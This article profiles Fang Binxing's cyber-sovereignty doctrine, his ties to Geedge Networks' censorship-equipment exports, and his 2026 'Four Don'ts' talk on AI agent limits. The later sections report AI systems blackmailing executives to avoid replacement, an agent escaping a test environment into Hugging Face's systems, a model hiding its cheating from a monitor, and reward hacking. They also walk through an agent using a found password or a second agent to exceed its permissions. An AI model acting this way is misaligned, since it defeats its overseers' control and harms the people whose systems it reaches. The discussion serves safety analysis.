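This answers the claim that sovereignty always obstructs information, but it leaves open what a government may not block, because all four rights belong to states. The 2016 paper quotes as a supporter a writer who says that internet sovereignty can mean either protecting citizens' privacy or letting the state invade it at will. Because the theory fits both cases equally well, it cannot justify the firewall by itself. Fang would still have to defend what the firewall blocks, which he had avoided doing in 2011.

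A second objection is that "one state, one vote" would leave decisions about the internet to governments, which now share the work of running it with companies, engineers and civil groups. A country with few internet users would also count for as much as India. Fang and colleagues accept a central role for the other groups in technical matters but reserve public policy for states, citing a declaration from a 2003 United Nations summit.

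### Dealings with Russia

Fang took the doctrine abroad early. In April 2023, RFE/RL's *Leaked Files Show China And Russia Sharing Tactics On Internet Control, Censorship*, by Daniil Belovodyev, Andrei Soshnikov and Reid Standish, described his Russian contacts. In December 2015, Fang met in Beijing with Igor Shchyogolev, a Kremlin aide on internet matters and former communications minister, and they agreed to hold a conference in Moscow. The Safe Internet League, a pro-censorship lobbying group funded by the Russian businessman Konstantin Malofeyev, organised the conference.

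The conference took place in April 2016. Eurozine's *China* reports that Fang came with Lu Wei, then head of China's internet regulator, and that Alexander Zharov, head of the Russian censorship agency Roskomnadzor, also attended. Fang and Lu told the audience that the world needed more cyber sovereignty, and CSIS reports that the Russians were receptive.

The evidence for Fang's part in this comes from the league's director, not the leaked files. In 2016 the director told The Guardian about the agreement in Beijing. The files cover meetings in 2017 and 2019 between the Chinese regulator and Roskomnadzor. In July 2017 Zharov asked to send specialists to China to study its filtering system, but the files do not show whether they went. RFE/RL does not report that Fang attended either meeting.

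In 2019 a new Russian law routed traffic through state-controlled equipment and created a national domain name system. Both measures resemble what Fang had recommended. That could reflect his influence, but Russian officials had their own reasons to want such a system and had several other Chinese contacts. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) says that Fang advised Russia on its online controls. The public record supports this in a general sense, since he promoted the policy in Moscow, but it shows no specific technical advice from him.

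### Fang's place in Geedge Networks

The link between Fang and Geedge begins with a national engineering laboratory for information content security. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) reports that Fang set it up at the end of 2008, while he was president of BUPT. In 2012 the laboratory moved to the Institute of Information Engineering, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That year, some of its staff formed a team there called MESA (Massive Effective Stream Analysis), which studies how to inspect large volumes of network traffic.

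Geedge started in Hainan in 2018, and much of its technical staff came from MESA, including its chief technology officer, Zheng Chao. The company said its core researchers came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, HIT and BUPT. Fang had studied or worked at two of the three. In 2023 the Greater Bay Area Science Forum still listed him as director of a national engineering research centre for content security. Judging by its name, the centre is probably the successor to the 2008 laboratory.

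Sources disagree about Fang's position at Geedge. Wu calls him chief scientist. The Globe and Mail calls him a co-founder, as do Tong and Cai (2025) in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* says he founded the company, and other accounts describe him as an investor. "Chief scientist" is the safest description because it names a definite role and fits his field. Confirming the other titles would require a company registration or a record of shares, and neither Tong and Cai nor Global Voices cites one. The profiles from Macau, Guangzhou and the science forum list his posts at length but don't mention Geedge.

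Fang spoke for Geedge at an event in Hainan in January 2024, where he described its aim as "promoting Chinese solutions to the world", along with Chinese technologies. He named the countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, as a priority. Geedge later advertised for staff who spoke English or another foreign language and would work for three to six months in countries such as Pakistan, Malaysia and Algeria.

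### The leaked files

Two collections of internal documents show what the company sold. According to Global Voices, journalists and rights groups, including Amnesty International and the research group InterSecLab, spent almost a year studying about 100,000 documents that leaked in 2024. They published their findings in September 2025. Then, on 11 September, more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge and MESA appeared online for anyone to download.

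The two collections probably overlap, since Wu says that the same researchers had already analysed the ordinary documents in the public release. About four-fifths of that release's roughly 600 gigabytes is one archive of software packages, so its size can be misleading. The source code had received little study when Wu wrote.

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that a telephone or internet company installs in its network to scan, filter or block traffic. Fang's generation of engineers had searched unencrypted pages for forbidden words. The gateway can also examine the pattern of a connection, which helps it identify an application even when the content is encrypted. A companion program, Cyber Narrator, lets officials search the records for individual users.

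The documents identify four foreign client countries:

- **Kazakhstan** was the first foreign government client, and the work dates from about 2019.
- **Ethiopia** followed around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region.
- **Pakistan** began using Geedge technology in 2023, after the Canadian company Sandvine withdrew.
- **Myanmar** also began in 2023, two years after its military coup. Global Voices reports that Geedge helped the junta to block 55 applications, including Signal and WhatsApp.

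Wu mentions another client country that nobody has identified. Geedge also worked within China, in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. In Xinjiang, where the state watches the Uyghur population closely, it tested a system that maps a person's contacts and raises an alert when that person enters a chosen area or changes SIM cards.

These records are good evidence of what Geedge built and where it installed its equipment, but weaker evidence of the consequences. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that the junta in Myanmar had used the equipment to target activists, though the junta could use it that way. They also found little about prices or contracts, and no explicit orders from the Chinese government.

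The arrangement fits awkwardly with the right of independence in Fang's doctrine, under which no outsider should constrain a country's network. Local officials choose what to block, but the client countries rely on Geedge, a foreign company, to run the equipment at the centre of their networks, and it updates the inspection system remotely from China. InterSecLab also found that students at MESA had access to data about the clients' internet users. Michael Caster of Article 19, a British free-expression group, told The Globe and Mail that national gateways of this kind split up the internet.

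Neither Fang nor Geedge appears to have answered the reports in public. The company calls itself a global provider of network security and intelligence equipment on its website. Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar whose data centre, according to the files, held Geedge equipment, denied helping with censorship or surveillance. The French group Thales, whose licensing software Geedge had used, said that its product contributed nothing to the surveillance.

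Researchers were still working through the files in 2026. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), reports that Geedge's research teams were studying how large language models could combine people's movements, contacts and browsing into profiles. The aim was to predict what people the company classed as "harmful" might do next. It is unclear how well any of this worked.

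In documents from 2024, the researchers complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips used to train and run AI models, and then turned to simpler databases of facts and relationships. Benson and Goldstein attribute this to American export controls and want stricter ones. The timing and the complaint support their explanation, but the shortage could also have come from a small budget or from competition with larger Chinese companies, which they also describe.

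## Views on the security of artificial intelligence

Fang approached artificial intelligence as a network security engineer, and his early writing on it deals largely with attack and defence. His book 人工智能安全 ("Artificial Intelligence Security") came out in Beijing in 2020, and an online article giving his views on the subject dates from 15 June that year. A later Chinese book with the same title lists both in its references.

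In 2021 he co-wrote two papers for the CAE's journal, one on attack and one on defense. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) described large-scale denial-of-service attacks that run without human direction, flooding a site with traffic until it fails. They also expected AI to imitate people well enough to trick others into giving up secrets, and to aim malicious code more precisely. According to the paper's Chinese abstract, they foresaw three later kinds of attack: those that adapt to their surroundings to stay hidden, those carried out by groups of cooperating programs, and those that evolve by themselves. They advised China to guard against these threats and build matching capabilities.

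The companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (2021), by Jia, Fang and colleagues, centers on a proposed "knowledge brain" for network security, which would combine large amounts of changing data from many sources to judge whether an attack is under way. For instance, a failed login, which means little by itself, is more suspicious if someone scanned the same machine the night before and the machine runs software with a known flaw. Connecting these facts could reduce false alarms, which had been a central difficulty of intrusion detection since Fang began working on it in Harbin.

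### Three meanings of AI security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "security" and "safety". The English-language *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (2025), which Fang edited, separates three subjects the word can cover. "AI for security" is the use of AI in attack and defence. "AI security" concerns weaknesses inside an AI system, and "AI safety" concerns the harm a system may do to the world around it.

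*AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a chapter that Fang co-wrote, uses the term "intrinsic security" for the weaknesses inside a system and divides them into data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. For example, an attacker might insert false examples into the training data or exploit a bug in the software library on which the model runs. *The Future of AI Security* (Gu and Fang, 2025) also covers the control of safety threats.

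The book also introduces the "artificial intelligence actant" (AIA), Fang's term for an AI system that acts. According to the publisher's description, it covers methods for assessing such systems and a "safely hoop", evidently a misprint for "safety hoop". The Chinese name for the device is AI保险箍. Its last character means a band or hoop, and may remind Chinese readers of the headband that restrains the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*.

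These ideas may predate 2025. The copyright line in Bookshare's catalogue entry for the English book points to the publisher of the 2020 Chinese book, so the English text is probably a translation or revision. Either way, Fang was writing about restraints on AI agents before his most widely reported talk on the subject.

### The talk of November 2026

Fang gave that talk, "On Derived Safety: Advocating the 'Four Don'ts' for Artificial Intelligence", on 20 November 2026 at a conference marking the 45th anniversary of the Chinese Information Processing Society. The main account is Song Yajuan's report for Guangming Online, *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How to draw boundaries for agents?"). Song quotes Fang at length only once and otherwise paraphrases, so some gaps in the argument may come from the summary.

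Fang began with the general claim that any new technology entering the field of security has two effects. The enabling effect (赋能效应) is what the technology lets people do, for good or ill. AI can screen for risks and give more accurate warnings, but it can also help criminals fake a voice or find a software flaw. The accompanying effect (伴生效应) is the risks the technology itself brings. A car's enabling effect, for example, is that it helps both ambulance drivers and bank robbers, and its accompanying effect is the risk of a crash.

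Derived safety (衍生安全) belongs to the accompanying effect, and Fang considers it the central part of the problem. He uses the term for cases where an agent, running on its own and without any technical defect, does something people neither wanted nor authorised. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, instead of only answering questions.

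Guangming describes the enabling effect as comparatively controllable, but gives no reason. That is hard to accept from the co-author of a paper on self-evolving attacks, since defenders cannot control what criminals do with AI. A more persuasive reason to single out derived safety is that ordinary defences are designed to detect intruders or bugs, and these cases may involve neither.

As evidence, Fang cited an OpenAI agent that had escaped its limits and agents that had blackmailed people. The first case is probably the incident that Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显* ("AI safety risks come to the fore"). OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In 2021 Fang had expected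 hostile people to build autonomous attacks, but this intrusion came from a developer's own test.

The blackmail most likely refers to experiments that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, published in 2025. Its researchers put models in charge of email at an invented company, where messages showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and no real person received a threat. The experiments therefore show what models can do under pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of practical danger than the OpenAI case.

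### Danger without consciousness

Fang said that AI can be dangerous even though there is no evidence that it has self-awareness or feelings. He argued that an agent that can plan and revise its intermediate goals becomes dangerous once its goal outweighs its constraints. It will then treat human intervention and rules as obstacles to the task, and may evade or resist them. Fang said this could lead the agent to exceed its authority, manipulate people and seize resources.

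The first part of this is sound. A chess program defends its queen because positions without one score badly, not because it fears the loss. Similarly, an agent does not need to fear being switched off to avoid it, and only has to work out that it could not finish its job afterwards. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made much the same argument in 2008.

As an example of what "weighing more" could mean, suppose training gives an agent 10 points for finishing a task and takes away 3 for breaking a rule. If the agent keeps to the rule, it has a 20 per cent chance of finishing and averages 2 points. If it breaks the rule, it has a 90 per cent chance and averages 9 points minus the penalty, or 6. Training will then favour breaking the rule. To reverse this, the penalty would have to exceed 7 points, or 14 if the checks caught only half of all violations.

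Real agents do not usually have a table of such weights, and training may leave a model with habits that no simple sum describes. Even with a heavily weighted goal, an agent can prevent an interruption only if it foresees it and has the means to stop it, such as access to its own off switch. Fang's argument is therefore strongest for capable agents with broad access to computers, which is also where it matters most.

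### Rewards and losses

According to Guangming, Fang contrasted traditional models, which are trained with a loss function and keep to "procedural justice" (过程正义), with reinforcement learning, which uses a reward function and one-sidedly pursues the best result. He called this difference the core reason agents break rules.

A loss function measures how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the model to make the number smaller. For a language model learning from text, the usual loss is

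*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each actual word, *yₜ*, after reading the words before it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt of its own and receives a reward, *R*. Training then raises the average reward, *J* = E[*R*].

The contrast does not hold mathematically. Both methods optimise a score, and maximising a reward *J* is the same as minimising a loss −*J*. A reward can also cover the process if a developer sets *R* = *r₁* + *r₂* + … + *rₙ* and gives or deducts points at every step.

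A loss function does not guarantee that a model uses a sound method. In 2016 American researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier learned to tell them apart by the snow, and training did not penalise this because the loss depended only on whether the label was right.

A language model that learns by predicting human text stays fairly close to what people have written, because training corrects it toward the example at every word. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things out, and training strengthens whatever scores well, including methods that nobody demonstrated or thought to forbid.

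Developers also often reward results. The Chinese company DeepSeek described doing so in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It rewarded an early version for a correct final answer and for laying out its work in the required format, but not for the quality of the steps in between. DeepSeek had tried scoring the steps, but reported that they were hard to define and judge and that the model learned to exploit the scorer.

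OpenAI researchers encountered a related problem the same year. They penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks, and the model learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. Developers can reward a model's process, but if they do it badly, the process may only look good.

Fang is right that result-based reinforcement learning can encourage an agent to get round its rules, but wrong to attribute this to the difference between a loss and a reward. His phrase "core reason" is also too strong, since an agent may learn bad behaviour from human text or overstep because its instructions were vague.

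Fang attributes the behaviour to poor training, but this seems at odds with his definition that the technology has no defect. The two are consistent only if "defect" means a failure to work as built. An agent that breaks a rule because its training rewarded doing so is working as built, and the mistake lies in what its developers chose to reward.

### The Four Don'ts

Fang's answer is a set of four limits, the 四不原则. Each pairs a freedom with a prohibition:

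1. AI may plan for itself, but may not rewrite its final goal.
2. AI may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
3. AI may use resources, but may not form a self-expanding loop.
4. AI may call on tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

Fang's list still allows agents to plan, improve themselves and act on other systems, but it reserves certain decisions for somebody else. The fourth limit is close to "least privilege", a rule that computer security engineers have followed since the 1970s, which gives each program only the access its job requires.

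A software agent might be assigned to correct errors in a company's customer records by Monday morning, but have permission only to read them. While looking through the files, it might find an administrator's password that someone left there by mistake.

Using the password would break the fourth limit on any sensible reading, although someone reading it literally could object that the agent changed no permission and only used what it found. The case is harder if the agent asks a second agent, which has access, to make the changes. The first agent's permissions stay the same, but it gets the result they were meant to prevent. To cover this, the limit would have to apply to what an agent can bring about as well as to its own listed access.

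If the agent instead stops and asks for approval, the principles do not identify who should answer. The employee who set the task may have no authority over the database. The database manager has the authority, but may receive fifty such requests a day and approve them all without reading them. The company might have another AI system answer, which would satisfy the wording of the fourth limit but defeat its purpose. It is also unclear whether an approval would cover one change, one weekend or every later task.

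An agent's own report is poor evidence that it followed the rules, since an agent that evades rules may also omit the evasion from its report. The company would need to record every action in a place that the agent cannot alter, and have someone examine the record. It could also plant a false password in a test system and see whether the agent tries it. A cyber range, of the kind Fang has long studied, would suit such a test, though Guangming reports no testing scheme from the talk.

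The other limits need similar work. Many agents receive their goal as a written instruction, and it can be hard to tell where the final goal stops and the plan begins. An agent told to increase sales might decide that its real task is to increase the number of orders, including ones that customers will cancel. To limit self-improvement, a developer could easily require approval before an agent changes its underlying model, but the agent may also keep notes that change its later behavior. Ordinary cloud software already rents more computers when traffic rises, and the added capacity brings in more customers and traffic. The third limit needs a ceiling on spending or computing power to distinguish this from the expansion that worries Fang.

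His reasoning has a deeper problem. If an agent can override its constraints, writing the Four Don'ts into its instructions only adds four more constraints it can override. The limits can work only if something outside the agent enforces them. In the example, the database itself should refuse the change, whatever the agent concludes about the deadline.

The AI researcher Zeng Yi would rely less on boundaries than Fang. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, which Zhao and colleagues covered, Zeng argued that scattered, single-point defences could not cover every risk. Zeng wanted models to have an inner capacity for moral judgement, built on self-perception and the ability to take another's point of view, as well as outside governance. Zeng's team had listed 176 types of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, which suggests that a list of prohibitions based on today's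 incidents may be too short. But an inner moral sense is much harder to inspect than a permission, and of the two approaches, a company could now apply only Fang's to protect a database.

The Four Don'ts also place no limits on what the people in charge may order. An agent could follow all four while tracking dissidents for a government, provided that the government had set the goal and granted the access. Like Fang's theory of cyber sovereignty, they specify who should have control but not how that party may use it.

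### Official language and the question of influence

Chinese officials said repeatedly in 2026 that AI must stay under human control. In March, asked about the American armed forces, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must lead in military uses of AI and keep it from running out of control (*Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, 2026). In June, the People's Daily article *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Safeguarding AI's high-quality development with high-level security", 2026) quoted President Xi Jinping's call to assess and prevent AI's potential risks. Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability", the newspaper recalled on 1 December.

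Fang's limits have the same aim as official statements but are more specific. "Controllable" could describe almost any arrangement in which a person has the final say, while an engineer could at least begin to write a test for "may not widen its own permissions". Official statements cover more subjects, including terrorism, war and national security.

The closest match to Fang's wording came on 23 September, when Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed the Security Council. Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and international cooperation to deal with AI's "intrinsic and derived risks" (内生和衍生风险), according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) ("China calls for AI to be a force for good and benefit humanity"). Fang uses the same two adjectives to distinguish weaknesses inside a system from harm that arises without a defect. Fu did not define them or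 mention Fang, and "derived" is a common word for indirect risks of any kind.

The talk cannot have shaped that speech, which came two months earlier. Fang's books and papers could have, since he had advised ministries for years, but officials may equally have influenced him, or both may have used terms that were already common. Other engineers were making the same general case. More than eight months before Fang's talk, Wu Hequan, another CAE academician, discussed how to limit the risks of AI agents in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). No source shows that Fang influenced China's AI policy, or that any regulator or company has adopted the Four Don'ts.
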